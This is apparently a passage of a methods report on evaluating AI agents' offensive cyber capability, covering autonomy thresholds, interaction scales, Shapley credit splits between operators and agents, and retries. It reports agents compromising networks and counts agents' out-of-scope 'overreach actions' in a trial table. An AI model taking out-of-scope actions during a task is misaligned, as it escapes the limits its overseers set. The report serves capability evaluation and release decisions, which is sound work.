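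OpenAI's own summary is also looser than the threshold. It describes Astra as able to find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The second phrase would still cover a run in which a person intervened twice in forty hours.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also committed to revising the framework, so the wording of the thresholds may change.

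### How little help still counts as "no human"

Someone always starts the agent, so "without human intervention" has to allow for some human work. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no human help after a person enters the target's address. Its designers had already done a great deal of work, including compiling a database of 3,253 valid tool modules that the system uses to correct its own commands. With that correction and a purpose-built memory switched off, its successes fell from 59 of 70 runs to 38. It still makes sense to credit the designers' work to the agent, because that work doesn't depend on the target and comes with the software. The capability then belongs to the whole system, not to the language model inside it.

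Supplied access, by contrast, can remove part of the task. For targets that required guessing a password, Li and colleagues limited running time by giving the agent a short list that contained the right one. This is a fair choice for testing how well the agent organizes an attack, but the success rate on those targets is the rate for an attacker who already has such a list. A similar caution applies to the range that the AISI tests found both Astra models could solve without human help. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a setup error had given the model a head start.

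Technical help during a run is harder to classify. In two of its ten runs against one service, Li and colleagues' agent opened a remote session but failed to connect to it, and both runs counted as failures. Somebody with no knowledge of security might have rescued them by reconnecting the session. A real attacker would readily try this, so counting these runs as failures understates the danger when the evaluator is judging misuse. When the evaluator is judging autonomy, they should count as failures, because an agent acting alone would have nobody to reconnect the session.

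One workable rule is to allow any help that a script written before the run could have given, such as restarting a process that has produced no output for half an hour. Pointing out that the agent has misunderstood the network would not qualify, because a script can't notice that. The evaluator can automate the allowed help and give it to every agent-alone run.

The rule may leave operators with less credit than they seem to deserve. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, A12's stalled agent reached the internal network after A12 told it to continue and then to look more widely. A script could send both messages. If agents with such a script reached the network as often as the teams did, much of what looked like the operators' skill would turn out to be persistence. The follow-up request in Astra's browser test is harder to judge. OpenAI could have named the official release as the target from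 the start, but it took experts to discover that the first success had been against a weaker build.

Li and colleagues instead limited the number of human interventions when they compared their own system with PentestGPT, which needs a person to operate it. The operator could copy and paste and write simple prompts that followed the tool's feedback, but any run with more than three interventions counted as a failure. PentestGPT succeeded in 18.57% of runs. The limit keeps expert knowledge out, but a run fails if it includes a trivial fourth message, while a run with three useful ones can still succeed. The resulting success rate measures neither the agent alone nor a human and agent working together freely.

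Evaluators who record each intervention and its content don't have to rely on a single cutoff for autonomy. In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs: four without help, three after a restart, and one after a hint about where to look. The evaluator can report a success rate of 40% with no help and 70% with restarts allowed. The run with the hint belongs to the team condition.

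## Additive and multiplicative measures of interaction

Once an evaluator has assigned every run to a condition, four success rates summarize the trial. Whether those rates show an interaction depends on how the evaluator compares them. The same four rates can show a positive interaction when compared by subtraction and a negative one when compared by division.

In a hypothetical trial, the condition with neither people nor the agent uses a scripted scanner, which succeeds in 2% of attempts (p0 = 0.02). People alone succeed in 10% (pH = 0.10), the agent alone in 20% (pA = 0.20), and the team in 40% (pHA = 0.40).

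### Three scales for the same rates

The interaction contrast uses differences in success rates. A person raises the scanner's success rate by 8 percentage points, and the agent raises it by 18. If those gains added up, the team would succeed in 28% of attempts. It succeeds in 40%, so the contrast is +0.12.

With ratios, the direction reverses. A person multiplies the scanner's rate by 5 and the agent multiplies it by 10. If the two effects multiplied, the team would succeed 50 times as often as the scanner, which is 100% of attempts. It succeeds only 20 times as often, so the ratio measure of interaction is 20/50:

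(pHA × p0) / (pH × pA) = (0.40 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.4

A value of 1 means no interaction on this scale, and a lower value means that the pair is less than multiplicative.

The third scale uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 40% means odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A person multiplies the scanner's odds by about 5.4 and the agent multiplies them by about 12.3, so multiplied effects would give the team 66.7 times the scanner's odds. The actual figure is 32.7, so the odds-ratio measure is 32.7/66.7, or about 0.49. When success is rare, odds are close to probabilities and the two multiplicative measures nearly agree. They differ more as success becomes common.

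| Scale | Team rate that would mean no interaction | Measure at the observed 40% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 28% | +0.12 | More than additive |
| Odds ratios | 58% | 0.49 | Less than multiplicative |
| Ratios | 100% | 0.40 | Less than multiplicative |

These results are consistent, because 40% is above 28% and below the other two figures. VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale therefore establishes only that the person and the agent both affect the outcome.

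Differences, ratios and odds all give the same rankings. A team that succeeds more often than either member alone does so on every scale, so the choice of scale can't create or remove synergy or negative complementarity. Changes in an effect's direction also appear on every scale, as when an operator does better than the scanner but lowers the agent's success rate.

### What a logistic coefficient measures

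Analysts usually get the odds-ratio measure from logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a sum of terms. For the invented trial, the fitted model is

log odds = −3.89 + 1.69H + 2.51A − 0.71HA

where H is 1 if the operator is present and 0 if not, and A does the same for the agent. The last coefficient, −0.71, is the logarithm of 0.49. Logistic regression is popular because it never predicts a success rate below 0 or above 1, and because it can easily adjust for a person's experience or a target's difficulty.

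The interaction in probabilities is +0.12, but an evaluator who sees the negative coefficient might report that the operator and the agent hinder each other. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) showed that the coefficient and the interaction in probabilities can have opposite signs, and that standard software does not test the significance of the latter. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) reports that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in such models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

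The signs can differ because the same step in log odds changes the success rate more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. If the invented team had succeeded in 57.6% of attempts, the coefficient would be zero, but the contrast would be about +0.30.

The contrast can also change from one target to another while the coefficient stays the same. Suppose an easier network multiplies the odds of success by ten in all four conditions. The coefficient is still −0.71, but the success rates become 17%, 53%, 71% and 87%, and the contrast falls from +0.12 to −0.20.

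To get the interaction in probabilities from a logistic model, the analyst converts the model's prediction for each of the four conditions into a success rate and calculates the contrast from those rates. The analyst also has to calculate the uncertainty of the contrast itself, because a significance test on the interaction coefficient does not test the contrast in probabilities. Norton and colleagues wrote software for these calculations.

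In *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, Simonsohn (2017) recommends using the interaction coefficient for basic research and the probabilities for applied questions. He distinguishes conceptual interactions, in which one factor changes the influence of another, from mechanical ones, which come from the shape of the logit curve. In his example of a mechanical interaction, someone who already loves a house will probably buy it, so learning that it is also a good investment barely raises the probability, even if the buyer's taste and the investment value are unrelated.

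By that rule, a decision about releasing a model needs probabilities. If an agent already breaks into nearly every network, an operator can't cause many more break-ins, and it doesn't matter to the decision that this limit is "mechanical". The coefficient might suit a researcher who treats break-ins as a proxy for skill. Even then, it isolates the conceptual interaction only if the operator's and agent's effects on the odds would multiply without one. Four success rates can't test that assumption, because a model with four coefficients fits any four rates exactly.

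Averaging the contrasts over targets can also produce a number that describes none of them, a problem Simonsohn credits to the econometrician William Greene. For example, the contrasts on the hard and easy networks average −0.04. An evaluator who tests several networks should report the contrast for each.

### Why decisions about numbers of break-ins need differences

Suppose a developer can keep the agent out of 100 attempts and wants to prevent as many break-ins as possible. In the invented trial, removing the agent from 100 attempts with an operator prevents 30 break-ins, because the success rate falls from 40% to 10%. Removing it from 100 attempts without an operator prevents 18, because the rate falls from 20% to 2%. A developer who compared ratios would wrongly choose the attempts without an operator, where the agent multiplies the success rate by 10 rather than 4. The additive contrast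 is the difference between the two options, 12 break-ins per 100 attempts.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they decide whom to protect first. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, which affected 0.11% of people with neither risk factor, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, and 4.5% of those with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 among non-smokers and by less than 5 among smokers. But removing it from homes would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers.

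*Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) notes that the STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies describe a "consensus" that the additive scale is better for public health and clinical decisions. VanderWeele and Knol agree but still recommend reporting both scales in almost every case, because each can be informative. In practice, studies rarely report the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interaction but only one study reported an additive measure. They suspect the reason is convenience, since logistic regression software prints the multiplicative measure automatically.

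Differences can also show that some break-ins needed both members. In the invented trial, people alone succeed in 10% of attempts and the agent alone in 20%. Even if those successes never overlapped, they would account for only 30% of attempts, but the team succeeds in 40%. If attempts are comparable across conditions, at least 10% must therefore succeed with both members present and fail with either one alone. The bound rises to 12%, the full contrast, if neither member ever spoils an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. That assumption is risky for intrusions because a supervisor can stop an agent that was about to get in.

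The contrast can be negative even when some targets require both members. In the earlier example of 100 targets, the operator alone could break into 40, the agent alone into 50 and the team into 70, so the contrast is −20 targets even though ten targets needed both members. The contrast can also be positive without the members improving each other's work, if they handle different stages of the intrusion.

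### When ratios generalize better

Ratios may be more useful than differences for predicting results on a new target. Suppose an agent doubles people's success rate on every network, from 2% to 4% on a hard one, from 10% to 20% on a medium one and from 40% to 80% on an easy one. The uplift is 2, 10 or 40 percentage points, depending on the network, but the ratio is always 2. Someone who knows how often people break into a fourth network unaided can therefore predict how often they will with the agent.

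Medical evidence gives this argument some support. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses, each of which pools several studies of one treatment. They measured how much of the variation between studies sampling error could not explain. Differences were noticeably less consistent across studies than ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably more consistent in 10 to 15%. They caution that their consistency measure is uncertain. Results about medical treatments also may not carry over to break-ins.

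Ratios are also less sensitive to the time limit. *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* gives this as a major reason that clinicians prefer them, since a risk ratio does not depend on a study's duration as long as it is the same for both groups. If success is rare and doubling the time limit doubles every success rate, the uplift also doubles, but the ratio stays the same. This pattern does not hold at higher rates, because a success rate of 60% cannot double.

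Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The success rate doubles when it rises from 2% to 4% and when it rises from 40% to 80%, but the failure rate is multiplied by 0.98 in the first case and by 0.33 in the second. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) revives Mindel Sheps's 1958 proposal to use the ratio of failure rates when an intervention makes an outcome more likely. It shows that this ratio is the same across groups if the intervention would produce the outcome by itself in a fixed share of cases, regardless of who would have had the outcome anyway.

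For intrusions, that condition is more plausible across people than across networks. The agent's own chance of getting in needn't change when a different person attacks the same network, but a harder network usually lowers both the agent's chance and the person's. The most stable measure may therefore depend on whether the evaluator is generalizing to new operators or to new targets, and only a trial that varies the operators or targets in question can identify it.

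### The independent-attempts benchmark

Additive and multiplicative measures both compare the team with a formula. A more concrete comparison is with a person and an agent who attack the same target separately and never communicate. Such a pair fails only if both members fail. If their failures are independent, the pair's success rate is

1 − (1 − pH)(1 − pA)

According to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, Chester Bliss introduced this formula in 1939 to predict how many animals would die from two poisons that acted independently. Pharmacologists now use it for drugs. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* gives the example of two antivirals that block 50% and 60% of their targets. The second drug blocks 60% of what the first leaves unblocked, so together they block 80%.

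Suppose people alone succeed in 50% of attempts, the agent alone in 60% and the team in 80%, and the empty condition never succeeds. The team outperforms either member alone and does exactly as well as two independent attackers would, with neither hindering the other. Yet the additive contrast is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.30. Its magnitude is the share of attempts in which both would have succeeded alone (0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30). A negative contrast can therefore mean that the members are redundant rather than that they interfere with each other.

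The benchmark also describes a practical alternative to teamwork, because anyone with a person and an agent could have them work separately. However, it favors separate work, because two separate attackers each get a full attempt, whereas a person who directs an agent for eight hours spends those hours on a single joint attempt.

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the benchmark for internal access depends on the agent's true success rate when working alone. If that rate is zero, the benchmark is 15%, the rate for people alone, and the teams' 65% is far above it. But if the agent would get inside in 59% of solo runs, the benchmark is also 65%. The trial had only one solo run of the agent, which is too few to rule out that the teams did no better than two separate attackers would have.

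Independence is a strong assumption, since people and agents tend to find the same targets easy. *Drug Combinations* gives a version of the formula that includes a correlation r between the two drugs' effects. If the person's solo rate is 50% and the agent's is 60%, the benchmark becomes 0.60 + 0.20(1 − r). This is 80% if their results are uncorrelated and falls to 60%, the agent's own rate, if the person succeeds only where the agent would have succeeded.

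A mix of easy and hard networks is enough to create such a correlation. Suppose half the attempts are on an easy network, where people succeed 90% of the time and the agent always does, and half are on a hard one, where people succeed 10% of the time and the agent 20%. The overall solo rates are again 50% and 60%, which gives a benchmark of 80%. But if a person and the agent attacked independently, at least one would succeed 100% of the time on the easy network and 28% on the hard one, an average of 64%. A team that matched this average would appear to fall 16 points short of the benchmark. Calculating the benchmark for each network separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

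If the team still falls short after that correction, interference becomes a more likely explanation, although some overlap may remain within each network. Redundancy can't explain why a team does worse than its better member, but interference can, for example if the agent lost time waiting for approval.

### Zeros, floors and ceilings

The ratio measure is not meaningful if the empty condition never succeeds, because a person's success rate cannot be expressed as a multiple of zero. Its formula then gives 0 as long as both solo rates are above zero, however well the team does, and an evaluator could mistake that for an extreme negative interaction. The odds-ratio measure has the same problem. The additive contrast remains valid, as do ratios that leave out the empty condition, such as pHA/pH.

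A small but nonzero p0 causes almost as much trouble. If the scanner in the first invented trial succeeds in 5% of attempts instead of 2%, the ratio measure rises from 0.4 to 1 and the interaction on that scale disappears, while the contrast moves only from +0.12 to +0.15.

A common fix for zeros is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. If the scanner never succeeds, this gives an estimated p0 of 2.4% after 20 runs and 0.25% after 200. With the other three rates unchanged, the ratio measure falls from 0.48 to 0.05, so it depends mainly on how often the evaluator ran the scanner.

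When the success rate is near zero in every condition, the contrast must be near zero too. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from the research organization RAND. In the trial, 157 people, half with AI and half without, attempted three multi-step attacks. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder attacks. The AI may have helped some people get further, but a success rate for the whole attack doesn't measure partial progress.

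High solo success rates force the contrast below zero. The team's success rate can't exceed 100%, so the contrast can't exceed 1 − pH − pA + p0. For the pair with solo rates of 50% and 60% and a p0 of zero, this limit is −0.10, so even a team that never failed would have a negative contrast. As agents approach a 100% success rate on a range, the limit approaches p0 − pH, which is negative whenever people do better than the empty condition. Logistic regression doesn't solve this problem, because a 100% success rate has infinite odds.

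The remedy is a harder target or a shorter time limit. Pilot runs can show whether pH + pA − p0 is far enough below 1 to leave room for a positive contrast.

### Choosing a scale before the trial

An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the results can also choose the conclusion. The first invented trial could be reported as synergy (+0.12 on the additive scale) or as diminishing returns (0.4 on the multiplicative scale). Preregistration, or publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, prevents this.

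The choice of scale should depend on the decision the trial will inform. For most intrusion trials, the additive contrast should be the primary measure, because decisions about release and access depend on how many break-ins would happen. The plan should pair it with the independent-attempts benchmark for each target, so that readers don't mistake redundancy for interference. If the purpose is to predict results on other networks, the primary measure should instead be whichever one was most stable across several networks in earlier trials. The ratio measure can be secondary in either case, provided that the evaluator measures p0 and finds it above zero.

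The plan also needs to define the empty condition, explain how the analysis will handle zeros, and set the maximum solo success rates in pilot runs for a target to count as hard enough. It should specify enough runs to estimate an interaction, which takes far more data than estimating uplift. The evaluator should also commit to publishing the number of successes and attempts in all four conditions for each target, so that readers can calculate the interaction on another scale if they prefer.

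## Dividing credit with two-player Shapley values

On the additive scale, the team's advantage over the empty condition has three parts: the operator's solo effect, the agent's solo effect and the interaction contrast. Sometimes all the credit has to be split between the two parties, for example when dividing a bounty between a tester and the company that supplied the agent. The Shapley value gives each party its solo effect plus half of the interaction.

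### Averaging the two joining orders

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains it with players who arrive one at a time in random order. Each player gets credit for how much the result changes when they arrive, and their value is the average of that credit over all possible orders, of which there are only two when there are two players.

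| Joining order | Operator's contribution | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, then agent | pH − p0 | pHA − pH |
| Agent, then operator | pHA − pA | pA − p0 |

Both rows add up to pHA − p0, the team's whole advantage. Averaging each column gives

Operator's value = ½(pH − p0) + ½(pHA − pA)

Agent's value = ½(pA − p0) + ½(pHA − pH)

The operator's value is therefore half the solo effect plus half the increment. Rearranging the terms shows where the interaction goes:

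Operator's value = (pH − p0) + ½(pHA − pH − pA + p0)

In the first invented example (pH = 0.20, pA = 0.45, pHA = 0.60, p0 = 0), the operator gets 0.175 and the agent 0.425, which add up to 0.60. Their credits differ by 0.25, as do their solo rates. The two differences are always equal because each member gets half of the interaction, so the team's success rate affects how much credit each member gets but not which of them gets more.

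In a two-by-two design, the operator's Shapley value equals what statisticians call the operator's main effect. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a factor's main effect as the average of half the cells minus the average of the other half. Here, that is the average of the two cells with an operator minus the average of the two without.

### The axiom behind the equal split

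Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, states three of them, while Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, split one of the three in two:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value that the whole group creates.
- Nullity: a player who never changes any result gets nothing.
- Symmetry: players who make the same difference to every group get the same credit.
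- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of the credits from the separate games.

The symmetry axiom forces the equal split, as dividing the trial into three imaginary games shows. The first game has value pH − p0 whenever the operator is present, regardless of the agent. The agent is null in this game, so nullity and efficiency give the whole amount to the operator. The second has value pA − p0 whenever the agent is present, and by the same argument all of it goes to the agent. The third has value equal to the interaction contrast, but only if both are present. Neither member achieves anything alone in that game, so they are interchangeable and symmetry requires equal credit. By additivity, summing each member's credit across the three games gives the formula above.

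Without symmetry, any fixed division of the interaction would satisfy the other axioms. The operator could get 90% of it, or none.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove their version of the theorem for cases where adding a player never lowers the result. Intrusion trials can break that condition, since some teams do worse than the agent alone, but Sobolev's version doesn't require it.

### Credit splits for the penetration-testing trial

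The table applies the formula to the trial by Yu and colleagues, with the empty condition set to zero.

| Outcome | Team | Operator's value | Agent's value | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 8.35 | 57.60 | −36.80 |
| Mean number of accepted findings | 15.3 | −0.55 | 15.85 | −12.3 |
| Rate of internal access | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Overreach actions per attempt | 25.25 | −23.68 | 48.93 | −48.15 |

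The operator gets 13% of the credit for the score and 62% for internal access. Negative credit in the overreach row is good because it means operators reduced out-of-scope actions on average.

These figures illustrate the method and don't estimate the true split, because the agent-alone cell contains a single run. On score, the operator's value is 46.35 minus half the agent's solo score. If repeated solo runs averaged 12 points, one team's score, the operator's value would be 40.35. If they averaged 135, the best team's score, it would be −21.15. Averages that extreme would be surprising.

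At the usual standard of evidence, one failed run by the agent alone can't rule out that it would gain internal access 95% of the time. At that rate, the operator's Shapley value for internal access would fall from 0.40 to −0.075.

### A fair division is not a causal finding

The symmetry axiom splits the interaction equally between the operator and the agent, whatever caused it. The +0.50 interaction on internal access might reflect the operators' skill or mere persistence, but the operator receives a credit of 0.25 from it either way.

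Defenders of the method can reply that the value does have a causal meaning as an average effect. *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, interprets a model's value this way, as its expected usefulness across the groups it might join. An operator's value is then the expected gain from adding an operator when there is a 50% chance that an agent is present.

That reply works, but real attackers don't have agents exactly half the time. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines main effects with adjustable weights on the other factors for such cases. Suppose nine in ten operators have an agent and nine in ten agents have an operator. With the trial's figures for internal access, adding an operator then raises the success rate by 0.60 on average (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.65), and adding an agent raises it by 0.45. These effects sum to 1.05,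 more than the 0.65 to be divided. Average effects under realistic weights need not add up to the total, so an evaluator who requires them to must give up those weights.

The Shapley value solves the but-for problem, because if each member would certainly have succeeded alone, each gets half the credit instead of none. But its symmetry also means that somebody who duplicates another person's work gets as much credit as the originator. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the "copier attack" in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. For example, an agent that succeeds alone only because its instructions contain an expert's written plan would share the credit equally with that expert.

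### Positive credit for an operator who lowers the result

The operator's Shapley value for score in the trial is +8.35, although the teams scored 10.05 points lower than the agent alone. The value is positive because it averages that loss with the 26.75 points that people scored without the agent. A manager deciding whether to put an operator in charge of this agent should use only the increment of −10.05 points.

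Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) write in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that a negative Shapley value means the system performs better without the player. This is correct for two players and an empty condition of zero, because a solo success rate can't be negative, so the average can be negative only if the increment is. But as the score shows, a positive value doesn't mean the system performs better with the player.

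Two trials can have identical Shapley values but opposite implications. In both rows below, which use invented numbers, the operator gets 0.175 and the agent 0.425.

| Human alone | Agent alone | Team | Operator's increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The operator more than doubles the agent's success rate in the top row and slightly lowers it in the bottom row. The credit split alone doesn't distinguish the two trials.

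Shapley credit can also reward bad choices. If the testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues earned their Shapley value in points, the average tester would get 26.75 for working without the agent and 8.35 for working with it, even though the team scores more than twice as high as the tester alone. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule with efficiency, nullity and additivity can guarantee that a person who chooses how to do a job earns the most by choosing the most valuable way. They show that a rule without additivity can guarantee this by dividing the result equally among everyone who could have contributed by any available route. Under that rule, the tester would get 13.38 points for working alone and 32.98 for working with the agent.

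### What counts as an absent player

Shapley values divide only what the team achieves beyond the empty condition, as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes explicit. Raising p0 therefore lowers each member's credit by half the increase. If an unattended scanner could earn 16.7 points in the trial, slightly more than the value of eight low-severity findings at two points each, the operator's credit for the score would fall to zero. The agent would still have 49.25 points.

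Absence can also mean that something weaker takes the player's place. When Yang and colleagues remove one language model from a group, they replace it with a baseline, which may do nothing or may be an older fixed model. An evaluator who replaces the operator with a script that sends "continue" measures the operator's value over that script, which could be much less than the operator's value over no replacement at all.

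Another difficulty is that somebody has to launch the agent, whereas the operator can work without it. If the evaluator enters zero for the agent alone because nobody started it, the operator's credit for the score rises from 8.35 to 46.35 and the agent's falls to 19.60, with no new runs. Treating a standard launch as part of every agent run avoids this, but the operator then gets no credit for the launch, which is reasonable if anyone could have done it. If few people have access to the agent, launching it may be the operator's most important contribution.

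Shapley worked through a similar case in which a landlord owns a field but does no work, and peasants without land can produce nothing. With one peasant, the two split the crop equally. If 64 peasants are available and any one of them can do all the work, the landlord gets 64/65 of the crop. An operator who is needed to launch 64 copies of a model, any one of which would succeed, gets the same share of the credit. The operator's share falls to one half if the evaluator counts the copies as a single agent.

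### Weights and restricted orders

One reply to these objections is to drop symmetry. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, studied a version that divides joint effects in proportion to weights. Other versions restrict the order in which players can join. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) uses one that rules out some groups of players, as when an agent can't run until a person starts it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps only the orders that match a known causal sequence.

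For two players, all of these versions differ only in how they divide the interaction.

| Rule | Score: operator | Score: agent | Internal access: operator | Internal access: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator always joins first | 26.75 | 39.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Both orders equally likely (Shapley) | 8.35 | 57.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Operator has three times the agent's weight | −0.85 | 66.80 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
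| Agent always joins first | −10.05 | 76.00 | 0.65 | 0 |

If the operator always joins first, the agent's credit is the uplift, and if the order is reversed, the operator's credit is the increment. In the weighted row, giving the operator more weight raises the operator's credit for internal access but lowers it for the score, because the interaction on score is negative and the operator takes a larger share of that loss.

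Neither the axioms nor more data can determine which weights to use. Lee and colleagues note that the credit split is usually the final product, so no later task can show that one set of weights was right. They recommend reporting results for a range of weights. With two players, the two restricted orders are the ends of that range, and the distance between them is the size of the interaction contrast. For instance, the operator's credit for internal access lies between 0.15 and 0.65.

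For decisions about releasing or supervising a model, evaluators should report all four cells without dividing the credit. The cells contain the uplift, the increment and the agent's solo rate, and readers can apply whatever division rule they prefer. A Shapley value is useful when someone has to divide a fixed amount, such as a payment, and the parties have agreed to treat the operator and the agent symmetrically.

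### Standard errors

The Shapley value and the interaction contrast both combine the same four rates. The contrast adds or subtracts each rate in full, whereas the Shapley value uses half of each. If the four cells are independent, then

SE(Shapley value) = ½ √(V0 + VH + VA + VHA) = ½ SE(interaction contrast)

where each V is the sampling variance of one cell's rate.

Suppose that the rates of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60 in the first invented example each come from 50 runs, and that p0 is known to be zero.

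| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's Shapley value | 0.175 | 0.057 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| Operator's increment | 0.15 | 0.099 | −0.04 to 0.34 |
| Interaction contrast | −0.05 | 0.114 | −0.27 to 0.17 |

The Shapley value is clearly above zero here, but the increment isn't. An evaluator who reported only the Shapley value could make it seem that the trial had shown operators help the agent. The Shapley value is more precise because it averages in the human-alone result, which provides no evidence about whether operators help the agent.

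Yu and colleagues paired people with similar experience, so the human-alone and team results probably rise and fall together. This makes the agent's Shapley value more precise, because its formula subtracts the human-alone result from the team result. The operator's formula adds the two results, so the operator's value becomes less precise and its standard error is more than half that of the contrast. An analyst can account for the pairing by resampling whole pairs.

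### Operator, model and scaffold as three players

The agent has at least two parts, the language model and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software that runs the model's commands, returns the output and stores the model's notes. Treating the model and the scaffold as separate players, alongside the human, gives eight cells, one for each combination of players. The success rates below are invented, and the rates for the human alone, the agent alone and the team are the same as in the earlier example.

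| Members present | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | An idle machine | 0 |
| Operator | A person works with ordinary tools | 0.20 |
| Model | Nobody runs the text it produces | 0 |
| Scaffold | The software has no model to plan for it | 0 |
| Operator and model | A person types in a chatbot's suggestions | 0.30 |
| Operator and scaffold | A person uses the agent's tools and notes | 0.25 |
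| Model and scaffold | The agent works alone | 0.45 |
| All three | The team | 0.60 |

Three players can join in six orders. The operator joins first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after the model and once after the scaffold. The weights on the operator's four contributions are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6:

⅓(0.20) + ⅙(0.30 − 0) + ⅙(0.25 − 0) + ⅓(0.60 − 0.45) ≈ 0.208

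The operator and the model each get 0.208, and the scaffold gets 0.183. The operator got 0.175 when the agent counted as one player, so splitting the agent into model and scaffold raised the operator's credit even though the team had not changed.

With three players, ordinary main effects also stop matching Shapley values. A main effect weights a player's four contributions equally, and game theorists call the result the Banzhaf value. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that the Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical for two players and differ for three. In this example, the Banzhaf values are 0.225, 0.225 and 0.20, which add up to 0.65 even though the team succeeds 60% of the time.

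Researchers have already run designs like this on the parts of an agent. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tested all 16 combinations of four modules, and *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. In Liu's tests of a small, older model on questions that required several documents, access to tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while an instruction to plan had a value of −0.029, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. With the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, the configurations tested differed by less than half a percentage point, so a component's credit may not carry over to another model.

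Each additional player doubles the number of cells, which encourages shortcuts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls the full calculation intractable for its teams of language models. Instead, it removes one worker at a time from a finished run and credits the planner separately, according to how much the workers helped. Removing one member at a time has the same drawback as any pair of ablations. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the credits would add up to only 29.15 of the 65.95 points.

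Yang and colleagues propose filling the cells without starting each run from scratch. They would replay a recorded run up to the removed model's first turn and let the remaining models continue from there. That could work for the cells without an operator, but a person who has already seen the network can't forget it, so the four cells with an operator need new participants or new targets.

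## Does the operator add capability or only reliability?

An operator who raises an agent's success rate on a target from 30% to 80% adds 50 percentage points, as does one who raises it from 0% to 50%. An attacker could get a similar result to the first operator's by running the agent alone several times, but rerunning the agent would not help where its success rate alone is 0%.

The **ceiling** of a condition is the set of targets it can compromise given enough attempts. Its **reliability** is how often it compromises a target in that set. An operator adds capability if the team can compromise targets that the agent alone never can, and adds reliability if the team succeeds more often on targets the agent can also compromise alone.

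Unskilled attackers can replace operators who add only reliability by paying for more runs, but if operators add capability, attackers have to find an expert.

### How many retries match a team

Suppose each run of the agent succeeds with probability pA, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − pA)^k. The agent matches the team once this reaches pHA, which requires

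k ≥ ln(1 − pHA) / ln(1 − pA)

With invented values of pA = 0.3 and pHA = 0.8, the formula gives 4.5, so the agent needs five runs to match the team. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 76% with four runs and 83% with five. The table keeps the team's success rate at 80% and varies the agent's.

| Agent's success rate per run | Runs needed to match the team |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 5 |
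| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A target is within an agent's ceiling even if the agent compromises it only once in a thousand runs, but few attackers would make the 1,609 independent runs needed for an 80% chance of success. Evaluators should therefore state the ceiling for a particular number of runs, such as the targets an agent can compromise within 100 runs.

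Retries also help only if the attacker can tell which run succeeded. A captured flag or control of a machine makes that obvious, but a list of suspected weaknesses doesn't. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for flaws in the institute's own research platform. Asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But it took the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to pick out the real problems. Running such a review five times would give them more reports to sort through.

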